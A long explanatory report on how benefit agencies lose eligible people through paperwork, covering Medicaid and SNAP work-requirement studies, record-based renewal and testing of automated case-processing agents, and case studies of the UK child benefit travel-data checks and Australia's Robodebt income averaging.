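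Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone and compared Arkansans of the affected ages with other age groups and other states. KFF Health News' *Study* reports that the uninsured rate among those Arkansans rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, while employment fell from about 42% to just below 39%. Employment fell by a similar amount in the comparison groups, so the work requirement did not raise employment and does not seem to have lowered it. *The role of nonfinancial factors* reports, in a review of coverage forecasts, that Medicaid and marketplace coverage among the affected Arkansans fell by more than 10 percentage points relative to the comparison groups.

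In the best-known result, more than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. That figure describes everyone the rule covered, and people who fell short were presumably more likely to lose coverage, so the share of the 18,000 closures that were wrongful was probably lower. Still, confusion was common enough to account for many of the losses. A third of those aged 30 to 49 with Medicaid or marketplace coverage had heard nothing about the policy, and nearly half of the target group did not know whether it applied to them, according to the Commonwealth Fund.

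A second survey in late 2019 covered 2,706 adults in Arkansas and three other states. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* reports that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court order, and that the rule had not raised employment over 18 months. Regaining coverage shows that people met Medicaid's other conditions, but not that they had worked 80 hours a month. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious problems paying off medical debt and 56% had delayed care because of cost.

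If a work rule has an age limit, an auditor can more directly separate the effect of paperwork from the effect of the rule itself. If procedural denials rise only among people below the age limit once the rule applies, that points to the rule's paperwork as the cause. Cook, Cox and East use SNAP's exemption for people aged 50 and over in this way in *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*.

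### Testing one step at a time

An auditor can also borrow the method of Homonoff and Somerville's San Francisco study of SNAP interview dates. Staff sorted cases by number within each language and interview type, then assigned dates in turn, so chance largely decided who got an early date. In 39,360 recertifications between 2014 and 2016, each day's delay in the interview cut a household's chance of recertifying by 0.38 percentage points, or about 10 points between the start and end of the month. The date would have made no difference if only ineligible households had failed to recertify.

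An automated agent constantly makes arbitrary choices like this, such as which file to open first or which day to send a letter. If one of those choices predicts who loses a benefit, the procedure is removing people for reasons other than eligibility. The agency can check this from its logs without contacting anyone.

The return rate in San Francisco also leaves out many households that were probably eligible. Only 48% of cases recertified. Of those that failed to, 46% returned within 90 days, most of them in the first month. Homonoff and Somerville checked the wage records of households that stayed away for at least a year. In the quarter when they dropped out, 85% had wages below SNAP's gross income limit and 58% had no wages. Some of these households would still have been ineligible for other reasons, since wage records omit pensions and self-employment income, but most were probably eligible.

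People with late dates attended their first interview as often as everyone else, so having less time to rebook probably explains much of the gap. The date had a smaller effect on people who received text messages from the office, but they had chosen to sign up and may have been more organised already.

*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) reports a Los Angeles trial that changed the interview for people who applied for SNAP through GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America. About two years earlier, the county had denied 34% of such applications over a missed interview and only 6.5% because the applicant did not qualify. The county had been choosing the interview time and announcing it by post.

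Between October 2020 and May 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 64,798 applications to two groups. Every applicant got a scheduled interview as usual. Three quarters also got a message with a number they could call to do the interview any time during opening hours, and about half of them called.

| Result | Scheduled interview only | With the option to ring |
|---|---|---|
| Approved within 5 days | 14% | 27% |
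| Approved within 30 days | 49% | 55% |

After adjustment for applicants' characteristics, the 30-day difference was 6.2 percentage points. Five months after application, the gap in the share who had ever received SNAP had shrunk to 2.2 points, as people in the first group reapplied or had their cases reopened. So roughly two thirds of the early difference was delay, and a third was exclusion that lasted at least five months. The share that was lasting exclusion may be an underestimate, because some people in the first group got the phone number when they reapplied.

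The easier interviews in the trial did not appear to let in people who did not qualify, because the gain came entirely from applicants whose forms suggested they were eligible. The effect of replacing scheduled interviews altogether is less clear, since the trial only added an option and the county had hired extra caseworkers during the pandemic. Dropping the interview might not raise approvals. Giannella and colleagues cite earlier research in which it did not, perhaps because caseworkers use the call to fix mistakes in the form.

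A federal trial was less encouraging. In late 2023 the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) denials due to incomplete information* tested a simpler way to upload documents in a large southern state. All 33,574 applicants were due to get text reminders, and half also got a personal link to a page where they could photograph and send documents without logging in. Of that half, 31% used the link. Denials for incomplete information fell by 1.1 percentage points, from 21.1%, but enrolment rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance.

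One explanation is that the link helped some ineligible people finish their applications, so the state refused them for a substantive reason instead. The share found ineligible did rise by 0.53 points, though this could also have been chance. Taken at face value, about half of the avoided procedural denials became approvals and half became findings of ineligibility. That is an improvement, because those people got an answer. But a fall in procedural denials does not show that more eligible people receive the benefit, so an auditor should ask a vendor for figures on both procedural denials and approvals. The trial was also weaker than planned, because a technical fault left most applicants with only two of seven messages.

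### Do burdens remove the people who need help least?

Some economists have argued that part of this loss is useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed in 1982 that a tedious procedure can screen out people who need a benefit less. Suppose a renewal takes four hours and is worth $90 to each of two people. A woman who could earn $25 an hour would give up $100 in earnings to renew, so she doesn't. A man with no work gives up much less, so he renews. The benefit goes to the person who needs it more, without the agency having to investigate either of them.

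The argument assumes that the main burden of applying is time and that people weigh it against the benefit. Deshpande and Li (2019) instead model the burden as mental effort, which makes the form hardest for people with little education or a lot of stress, who often need the money most. Homonoff and Somerville cite Deshpande and Li's finding that when offices handling disability benefits closed, applications fell most among people with less education.

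The evidence on applications is mixed. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) found that information and help with SNAP applications brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. In Los Angeles, the option to call helped most among applicants poor enough to qualify for emergency processing, but their interviews were also scheduled sooner, which may explain some of the difference.

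The argument is much weaker for renewals. The households that lost SNAP because of a late interview date were no less needy than average. They also didn't seem to be deciding whether the interview was worth the effort, because people with late dates had the most to lose by missing the first interview, yet were no more likely to attend it. Forgetting an appointment is a poor sign that someone doesn't need the benefit, and people at renewal have already shown that they want it enough to apply.

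Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2026) linked SNAP records to credit reports for people who were approved because interviews were flexible. These people's debts and missed payments fell and their credit scores rose, so the money clearly mattered to people whom the old procedure would have screened out. Software that fills in forms would weaken the screening argument further, because it would save time only for people who had it.

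### Before launch

An agency can use the same measures before an agent handles a real case, by testing it on invented households for which the right outcome is known. One household might have a payslip waiting unread on the closing date, another a returned letter, and a third app income that no employer reports. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) suggests less obvious cases. A person may qualify for two exemptions, and a system that allows only one may record the less useful of them. A person with a permanent disability may lose coverage because the system assumes that every medical exemption needs renewing. The guide comes from advocates who oppose the work requirement, but these are ordinary software faults that any tester would want to find.

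The tester should then change only the household's language, or add a disability that is irrelevant to the rule, and check that the outcome stays the same. With a language-model agent, the tester should run each household's case several times, because the agent may close it once in twenty attempts. The test can only cover situations that someone thought of, so real users need to try the forms and letters as well. The guide recommends a pilot that records how many people complete each step, and how many uploads fail and why.

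In a parallel run, the agent processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. Staff follow up a sample of the people whose cases it would have closed, who all still have their benefits. Comparing the agent's decisions only with those made under the existing procedure would miss any errors they share, because the existing procedure also closes cases wrongly. A parallel run can't show how people would respond to the agent's letters unless the agency sends them.

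New Hampshire ended up with something similar when it introduced a Medicaid work requirement but did not enforce the penalties. About 17,000 people, or 67%, had not shown that they complied, according to *Public Views on Medicaid Work Requirements and Mandatory Premiums in Kentucky*, and they kept their insurance. Until June 2027, other states can use the optional federal grace period to count the people they would have disenrolled and find out how many were working or exempt.

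### After launch, and when to stop

After launch, the agency should break each count down by the step that failed, because each failure needs a different remedy. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub recommends separate counts for people who never replied, people who sent a document that the agency rejected, and people who said the agency's data was wrong. It also recommends breaking the counts down by demographic group.

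Broad categories can hide differences in who loses coverage. In New York, GAO found that more than 33% of renewals ended in disenrolment for people who preferred to read French Creole, Nepali or Japanese, compared with 16% to 18% for those who preferred Arabic, Swahili or Somali. A single category for "other languages" would have averaged these rates together. Of the five states GAO examined, only New York and Wisconsin had analysed results by language, and GAO lists no breakdown by disability for any of them. Nationally, CMS found that people enrolled because of a disability were the least likely to lose full coverage, at 7%. But that group excludes disabled people who qualify through low income, and they are the ones who may have to prove an exemption from the work rule.

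A stop rule halts closures automatically when a measure reaches a set level. The 90-day return rate arrives too late to be that measure, because an agency that closes 10,000 cases a month would have closed 30,000 before it had the first full result. The number of procedural closures per 100 renewals is available at once, and the parallel run provides a normal level to compare it with.

Suppose that level is 8 per 100 and the agency processes 2,000 renewals a week. It should expect about 160 procedural closures, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 196, three standard deviations higher. The agency could stop when closures exceed that limit. For a language group with 100 renewals a week, the same rule would not trigger until closures had doubled to more than 16. Pooling four weeks lowers the limit to about 12 per 100 but delays the warning.

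This rule detects only a change for the worse, so an agency whose normal level already includes many wrongful closures needs another check. Each week staff could take 50 cases that are about to close, look for unread post and ring the person. If more than a handful prove eligible, the agency would stop closing cases. None of the studies here tested a threshold. The agency has to choose one by weighing the harm of a wrongful closure against a few more weeks of payments to people who no longer qualify, and should do so before launch, when nobody is under pressure to explain a bad week.

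Pauses on this scale are practical. During the Medicaid unwinding, CMS reviewed states' renewal figures weekly and required some states to pause procedural closures, in some cases after finding that their systems assessed eligibility for whole households instead of for each member. In June 2024, ten states and the District of Columbia had paused at least some procedural closures.

The off switch must stop the job that closes cases, because turning off only the agent would leave deadlines running while nobody reads the incoming post. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub recommends a switch that can cover one group or everyone, and a way to reinstate people in batches. To make batch reinstatement possible, the system must record which item was missing and which rule closed each case. Otherwise the agency may know that it wrongly closed 345 cases but not which ones.

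## Check existing records before asking for documents

When an agency can confirm eligibility from existing records, it doesn't need to send a form, so people have no deadline to miss. Danny Mintz of Code for America, quoted in StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems*, describes an ex parte renewal as a letter that replaces a 50-page packet. McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* and concluded that this kind of automation does substantially more than outreach and reminders to keep eligible people covered.

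### The check, step by step

Federal law requires Medicaid agencies to try the records first. The regulations on how to do it have changed recently, because the 2025 law suspended a set of 2024 amendments and left no enforceable text on renewals. In its June rule, CMS (2026) restored the earlier wording until October 2034, so an agent built from the 2024 text would follow the wrong version. For an adult subject to the work requirement, the rules now amount to this procedure:

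1. Take one person, even if several people share a case.
2. Fetch the records that the state holds or can reasonably obtain. Staff may have to fetch some of them by hand.
3. Look for an exclusion, a status that puts the person outside the work requirement, such as having a child aged 13 or under.
4. If there is none, look for the required number of months of compliance since the last renewal. A month counts if the person worked 80 hours, studied at least half-time, combined activities to reach 80 hours, or had an income of at least $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Some people also qualify for an exception, for instance because they recently left prison.
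5. If the records settle this and the other conditions, renew. The person does not have to sign or return anything.
6. If they don't, ask the person for what is missing.

The software must try every route in step 4 before it reaches step 6. If a man qualified last time through his working hours but the wage data no longer shows enough of them, the state must still check for study, volunteering, sufficient income and exceptions before it writes to him. It must also add up partial results from different records.

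States may choose the order in which they check their sources, but they should check for exclusions first where they can. CMS encourages them to prefer a status that lasts. For example, a parent's exclusion ends when the child turns 14, while American Indian status never needs checking again. The table lists the main sources alongside the gaps described by CMS, McIntyre and colleagues, and *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies as States Prepare* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026).

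| Record | What it can confirm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid case file | Children's ages, pregnancy, American Indian status | Changes that nobody reported |
| SNAP and cash-aid files | Income, compliance with those programmes' work rules | Only half of states run Medicaid and SNAP on an integrated system |
| Employers' quarterly wage reports | Wages | Arrive late and omit self-employed and gig workers |
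| Commercial payroll data | Recent pay, sometimes hours | Covers a minority of workers |
| Medical claims from the past 12 months | Frailty, pregnancy, addiction treatment | Some take six months to a year to appear |
| College enrolment data | Half-time study | Can miss community colleges and trade schools |

### When a record and a statement agree

A person's own figure for their income rarely matches the record to the dollar. Federal rules therefore ask whether the two are "reasonably compatible". Under eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*, two income figures are compatible if both fall on the same side of the relevant limit. Writing $s$ for the stated income, $r$ for the recorded income and $L$ for the limit, they agree when

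$$(s \le L \text{ and } r \le L) \quad \text{or} \quad (s > L \text{ and } r > L)$$

The first row below comes from *Reasonable Compatibility Examples*, staff guidance from Arizona's Medicaid agency (AHCCCS) that uses the 2014 limit of $1,274 a month. The other rows apply the same limit to invented figures.

| Stated | Recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,150 | $1,220 | Compatible, and eligible on income |
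| $1,300 | $1,400 | Compatible, and over the limit |
| $1,250 | $1,320 | Depends on the state's tolerance |
| $1,300 | $1,220 | Arizona accepts the statement, so over the limit |

For cases like the third row, states may set a tolerance as a percentage or a dollar amount (KFF, 2015). Missouri Family Support Division's *Reasonable Compatibility* sets it at 10%. The gap in the third row is $70, or 5.6% of the stated income, so a state using a 10% tolerance measured against the stated income would accept the person's statement without asking for a document.

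The fourth row follows AHCCCS's *Using Reasonable Compatibility for Income*, which tells staff to stop checking once a customer reports income above the limit. The Florida Department of Children and Families likewise accepts a statement of excess income when it has no electronic data. Both agencies therefore accept a person's statement without proof when it counts against that person. This is usually sensible, since few people overstate their income to a benefits office, but someone who enters yearly pay in a box for monthly pay would also lose coverage without a check. An agent could easily ask the person to confirm the figure.

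The work requirement complicates the comparison because it adds a minimum income to a test that had only a maximum. Suppose a woman reports $650 a month and the record shows $520. Both figures are well under the income limit, but only the reported one reaches the $580 that would show compliance with the work requirement. An agent should therefore run the comparison separately for each threshold and store separate results.

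If the figures are incompatible, the agency must seek more information, but a statement that reasonably explains the difference can be enough. Under the general rule in eCFR, the agency may ask for a document only if electronic data is unavailable and setting up a data match would not be effective. Under the Mississippi Administrative Code, staff first compare the figures against a tolerance or wait for a second data source. They request documents only if they can't reach the person, the person's explanation is not reasonable, or no electronic source covers the income.

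Through 2027, states may accept other information in place of a document for the work requirement. From 1 January 2028, CMS will generally make them require a document if the records don't settle the matter and the person can reasonably get one.

An agency can renew someone's coverage from data alone, but under the eCFR it may not end coverage based on data without first seeking information from the person. A designer can enforce this rule by letting the record-checking agent renew cases but not close them.

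### A hotel cleaner with an old wage record

Suppose a woman who lives alone cleans rooms at a hotel, and her shifts vary with bookings. Her current Medicaid period runs from January to June 2027, and her state requires one month of compliance within it. She earned $360 in January, $860 in February and $380 in March. Her February earnings alone meet the requirement, but the state doesn't know that yet.

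Most states start the check at least 60 days before coverage ends, so hers begins in mid-April. As McIntyre and colleagues point out, the wage reports for January to March may not have reached the agency by then. If so, the latest report covers October to December, before the period under review, and can't show whether she complied, however much she earned.

A system that looked only at wage reports would now send her a form. But she also receives SNAP, and its file holds her March pay of $380. That is below $580, and the file doesn't give her hours. In this situation CMS lets states convert pay into hours at the minimum wage, which gives 52. The college data shows that she is taking one three-credit course. The rule counts each credit as three hours of study a week and each month as 4.33 weeks:

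$$\frac{380}{7.25} + 3 \times 3 \times 4.33 \approx 52 + 39 = 91 \text{ hours}$$

She passes for March, and the state can renew her coverage without contacting her if it has adopted the conversion and connected the college data.

Without the course, the April check would fail, but the software could run it again when the wage report arrives in May. Some states already use data to complete renewals after sending a form. The May report would show $1,600 for the whole quarter. Dividing by three gives $533 a month, which makes it look as though she never reached $580. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same averaging error, with the opposite effect.

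A quarterly total can still settle some cases. If it is $1,740 or more, at least one month must have reached $580, because three months below $580 would add up to less. If it is below $580, no month can have reached $580 from that employer's wages. A total in between doesn't settle the question by itself. For the cleaner, the total and the March payslips together are enough. She earned $1,600 in the quarter and $380 in March, which leaves $1,220 for January and February, so she must have earned at least $610 in one of them. A state would have to decide whether its auditors accept this arithmetic. If they don't, the agent would only need to ask her what she earned in February.

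### The household error of 2023

Members of the same family can have different Medicaid income limits. In states that expanded Medicaid, the limit for most adults is 138% of the federal poverty level, while the national median limit for children is 255%, according to Brooks and colleagues. In a family with income at 180%, the parents may have become ineligible while the children remain well within their limit.

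During the unwinding, many states' systems ran the ex parte check on the household as a unit. If the records could not confirm one parent's eligibility, the system sent a form covering everyone. If the parent didn't return it, the system closed every case on the form, even for children whose eligibility the records had already established. A parent who knew they now earned too much to qualify had little reason to reply, and may not have realised that the children's insurance depended on it.

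CMS found the fault while monitoring the unwinding. At the end of August 2023 it wrote to every state, telling them to check their systems for it. In September it announced that 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. The affected states had to stop procedural closures for the people at risk, reinstate those who had wrongly lost coverage, and change their systems to test each person separately. States that needed time to reprogram had to use a temporary workaround.

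The federal requirement to renew from records was about a decade old when the unwinding exposed the fault, so the fault had probably been closing cases for years. A test with one invented family would have caught it. The tester sets up a child whose eligibility the records confirm and a parent whose eligibility they don't, leaves the form unanswered, and checks that the child stays insured. A state's overall ex parte rate would not have been enough to identify the fault, because a low rate can have many causes.

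That test is worth repeating now because, from January, many parents of teenagers will have to show that they work while their children will not, and two adults in one home may face different obligations. Software could also make mistakes when converting pay into hours, because Medicaid usually counts income by household. If a couple's recorded income of $380 converts to 52 hours, those hours belong to the two of them together, and CMS requires the state to divide them by a reasonable method. Software that credited each partner with all 52 would count the same work twice.

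### How far renewal without paperwork reaches

CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) covers 5.7 million people whose renewals were due in May.

| Outcome | Share of people due |
|---|---|
| Renewed ex parte | 48% |
| Renewed with a form | 20% |
| Closed for procedural reasons | 15% |
| Found ineligible | 5% |
| Still pending at the end of the month | 13% |

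When existing records could not settle a case, it was three times as likely to be closed for procedural reasons as because the person was found ineligible. In one month, about 850,000 people lost coverage for procedural reasons. Rates of ex parte renewal, which relies on existing records instead of a form, ranged from 7% to 82% across states. The lowest rates may slightly understate how often states renewed coverage from data, because some states count a renewal as form-based if they sent a form before completing it from data.

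Much of the variation comes from how well a state uses the data it has. In Minnesota, Code for America examined the failure codes that sent cases to manual review. It estimated that caseworkers were spending an average of 70 minutes on each renewal. According to StateScoop, semi-automated case selection, automated notices and other changes cut that to 11 minutes. In a survey cited by McIntyre and colleagues, 39 states said they had improved their system rules around the unwinding, and 22 said they had added data sources. Officials elsewhere said that money, staff and time held them back more than technical limits.

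The best estimate of what better rules can achieve comes from a project in which CMS and the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, helped several states apply their existing rules and data. Compared with other states, their ex parte (automatic) renewal rates rose by 21.6 percentage points and procedural closures fell by 8.3 points. Total renewals rose by only 7.7 points, so roughly two thirds of the extra automatic renewals went to people who would have kept their coverage by returning a form. Those people were spared the paperwork, but the rise in an agency's ex parte rate overstates how many wrongful closures it prevented. The states that received help may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

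These rates will be hard to maintain under the work requirement. Many states raised them during the unwinding by using older income data, with federal permission. McIntyre and colleagues think states are unlikely to be allowed to use older data to check recent work. When Arkansas and New Hampshire prepared work requirements, they could automatically clear half to two thirds of the people affected.

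### What document-reading tools add

Brooks and colleagues found that a small but growing number of states use AI to extract information from uploaded documents. In most cases, states use the tool only after they have asked for a document and the person has sent it. It can shorten a queue like Oklahoma's, but it doesn't help people who never opened the letter asking for the document.

An automated agent could do more with papers the state already has. The hotel cleaner's March payslip might exist only as a scan in her SNAP file, where a data match can't use it. The federal rule requires a state to check the case record, among other information, so an agent that read the scan in April could prevent a request to send the same payslip again.

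If the tool reads $380 as $880, it may renew someone who doesn't qualify, but if it reads $880 as $380, the state asks for proof that it already has. A page that the tool cannot read should go to staff marked "received, not yet read", because a blank field would look the same as a missing document. The tool should also keep the image beside the extracted number so staff can compare them.

States can reach high ex parte renewal rates without these tools. Arizona renewed 82% of people ex parte in 2024, and neither Arizona nor Minnesota told StateScoop of plans for new AI tools. Mintz warned that adding a new tool to an old system creates liabilities for staff and the system. Jennifer Pahlka and Cassandra Madison, who run two other civic technology non-profits, have argued that AI could make states better informed buyers and more capable builders. Both views can be right, since a state could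 use AI to analyse its failure codes without letting it handle cases.

### Payroll data, privacy and people with no records

Commercial payroll databases are more up to date than quarterly wage reports, but they have large gaps. The Work Number, owned by the credit bureau Equifax, covered 35% to 40% of the working population in 2016, according to a GAO report cited by McIntyre and colleagues. The share may be lower among low-paid workers. A query can cost as much as $15. At that price, checking 200,000 people twice a year would cost $6 million, and more than half the searches might find nothing. A state could save money by querying the database only when its own records were not enough.

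Consent-based verification reaches people those databases miss. The person logs in to a payroll provider, delivery app or bank account and lets a tool send the agency an income report. CBPP's *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses Through Effective Implementation*, from a research group that opposes the work requirement, recommends it, especially for gig workers. The delivery driver in Tulsa could prove his income this way in a few minutes. But this is not an ex parte check, because he has to respond to a request first. A pilot of a similar tool in Louisiana had a response rate of 7%. CMS is testing its own version, called Emmy.

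A less visible drawback is the loss of privacy. To spare people a form, states must search a year of medical claims for signs of frailty, which can include addiction treatment. Some people would rather send a payslip than have software read their medical history, but the rule does not give them that choice. CMS reminds states to obey privacy law. It also lets them stop searching once they have confirmed compliance, unless they have information that points to an exclusion. A state could therefore check income first and open the claims only if income does not settle the case. But a medical exclusion would protect the person for longer than one good month of wages, because excluded people do not face any extra checks between renewals.

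Some people have no records to find. The rule counts unpaid work and work in exchange for goods, and CMS gives the example of a building superintendent who receives free rent instead of wages. He may work well over 80 hours a month without appearing in any payroll system. Someone who cares for a neighbour or whose papers burned in a house fire is in a similar position. The general Medicaid rules already require agencies to accept a person's own statement, case by case, when documents don't exist or are not reasonably available, for example because of homelessness, domestic violence or a natural disaster. The main exception is when the law specifically requires a document, as it does for citizenship.

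After the stricter standard begins in 2028, states must still accept other information when someone cannot reasonably get a document, but each state decides what is sufficient. The agent's designers need that decision in writing. Otherwise the software may keep asking the superintendent for payslips until his deadline passes.

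## Treat a mismatch between records as a question

An agency that renews benefits from its records can search the same records for people who no longer qualify. The search flags cases where two sources seem to disagree, such as a flight out of the country with no flight back. A flag shows that something is wrong or missing, but not what. Mistakes often start with how the flag is labelled. If a search finds no return flight, the accurate entry is "no return flight found". If a programmer names the field "left the country" instead, every later step will rely on a departure that nobody has established, including any step where a language model reads the file.

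A return flight can be missing because the person stayed abroad, came home by a route the data doesn't cover, or never left. The record may also belong to someone else. Suppose 1,000 people on a caseload share a common name and were born over a span of 30 years, or about 10,957 days. They form 499,500 possible pairs. If births fall evenly across those days, the number of pairs who also share a date of birth is about

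$$\frac{499{,}500}{10{,}957} \approx 46$$

Matching on name and birth date alone could therefore merge the records of dozens of people with that name. An address or identity number would separate most of them, but only if both databases hold it.

Averaging causes a different error, because it replaces each month's actual amount with a figure that may not match any month. Michigan's unemployment agency averaged quarterly wages, and Australia averaged whole years of income.

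### The UK child benefit checks of 2025

About 6.9 million families in the UK receive Child Benefit. With some exceptions, the parent must live in the UK. But a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), until the child turns 16, so one who emigrates without telling HMRC could keep receiving the benefit for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of how HMRC tried to find these parents.

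HMRC used travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. Most of it is passenger information that carriers send before departure, so it includes people who booked and then stayed at home. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not prove where someone lived and was only a starting point for further enquiries.

In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants and found 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff removed 79 from the list for reasons such as government service overseas, and another 527 because payroll tax (PAYE) records showed they still had a job in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 2,245 (61%) ineligible, a higher rate than in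 its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments first, although 1,411 eligible families had their payments suspended too.

The full exercise began in August 2025 with three changes. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped, because the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use were not available in time and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It also wrote a much longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and did not test it. Finally, the Home Office search accidentally covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the exercise had begun.

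The longer search flagged two families whom a search of the previous 12 months would have missed. Simon Pilbrow took his wife and children to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. In 2025 HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. Sharna Vincent's family did not make their planned trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. She received her letter two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

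By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July 2026 about 14,400 of them (61%) had proved eligible and about 9,300 (39%) ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of a local airport and come home through Dublin, 744 of the 826 families were eligible.

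Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the eligible families affected by the checks would make up less than 1% of all recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was accurate, but it obscured the risk because HMRC had divided by everyone who receives the benefit, whereas three in five of the families whose payments it stopped were eligible.

HMRC says staff made every decision to suspend, but the exercise still went wrong at a speed more typical of software. The National Audit Office's weekly figures imply that HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September and closed only about 240 of them. It then began opening several thousand a week. Problems were apparent by mid-October, but HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week.

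*HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases should have been enough if anyone had counted them separately. Across the whole pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated were wrong, which would be about 64 of the 140. At the rate later found in Northern Ireland, about 126 would have been wrong.

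### What HMRC changed

At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check. By mid-November it had restored payments to 5,327 families using that check alone. HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm over the phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. It backdated the payments of families it found eligible. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

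HMRC started again in March 2026 with only 50 new enquiries a week.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Journeys covered | Air | Air | Air, sea and rail |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for European destinations, 18 for others | 15, fewer for short trips |
| When payments stop | At once | At once | If there is no reply within a month |

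The new process also leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the supposed absence. Those cases should never have been on the list, since where a parent was in 2022 has little bearing on a claim for a baby born in 2024.

By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks presents as an improvement on 39%. The better checks probably helped, but the figure covers only the first sixth of the cases, and in the first rollout the ineligible share rose from 8% in December to 41% by February.

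That jump also affects how to read the 39%. At the end of December HMRC had found only about 1,000 families ineligible. Another 5,600 had not answered its letters and calls. According to Dunton, Marks told MPs in January that HMRC deemed these people to have left the country. By the end of February the ineligible total was 9,600. Many of the people who did not reply had presumably emigrated, since people living abroad are unlikely to see letters sent to a UK address. But HMRC ends payments when people don't reply, so its count of ineligible families includes both those proven to have left and those denied for not responding. The total has since fallen by about 300, largely because families asked HMRC to look again and sent more evidence. HMRC also thinks that accepting confirmation by phone made the check easier to pass, so some of the 14,400 may live abroad.

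HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it is considering a longer search period, this time intentionally, with a safeguard for absences that predate the claim. The longer search would again pick up trips like the Pilbrows' week in Vienna, so the payroll check and the month to reply would matter more.

### Robodebt

Australia had already shown how much harm an agency can do by treating a mismatch as a debt. A programme begun in 2015, popularly known as Robodebt, set out to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the programme relied heavily on "income averaging". The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, compared the result with what the person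 had reported each fortnight, and treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

An invented example shows the error. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and from January to June she earns nothing, reports no earnings and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights.

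| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $50 |

Her income for the year was $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight across 26 fortnights. On that figure the benefit should have fallen by half of $900, leaving $50. The false debt is

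$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = \$5{,}850$$

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. A 10% penalty, which the real programme could add, would bring the bill to $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the earnings of people on benefits often vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. An annual total can still be a fair reason to ask a question. If the woman had claimed in all 26 fortnights and reported $10,000 in total, a tax record of $26,000 would leave $16,000 unexplained. Even then, the size of any debt would depend on which fortnights she had earned it in, and Australian law required the department to use actual fortnightly earnings.

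The department had previously treated tax data with more care. Compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed, according to Royal Commission text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax figure without confirmation from anyone, and the recipient had to disprove it or owe the money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. A former café worker had to ask a business that might have closed for a payslip from 2011, and if she could not get it, the department treated the missing record as a debt.

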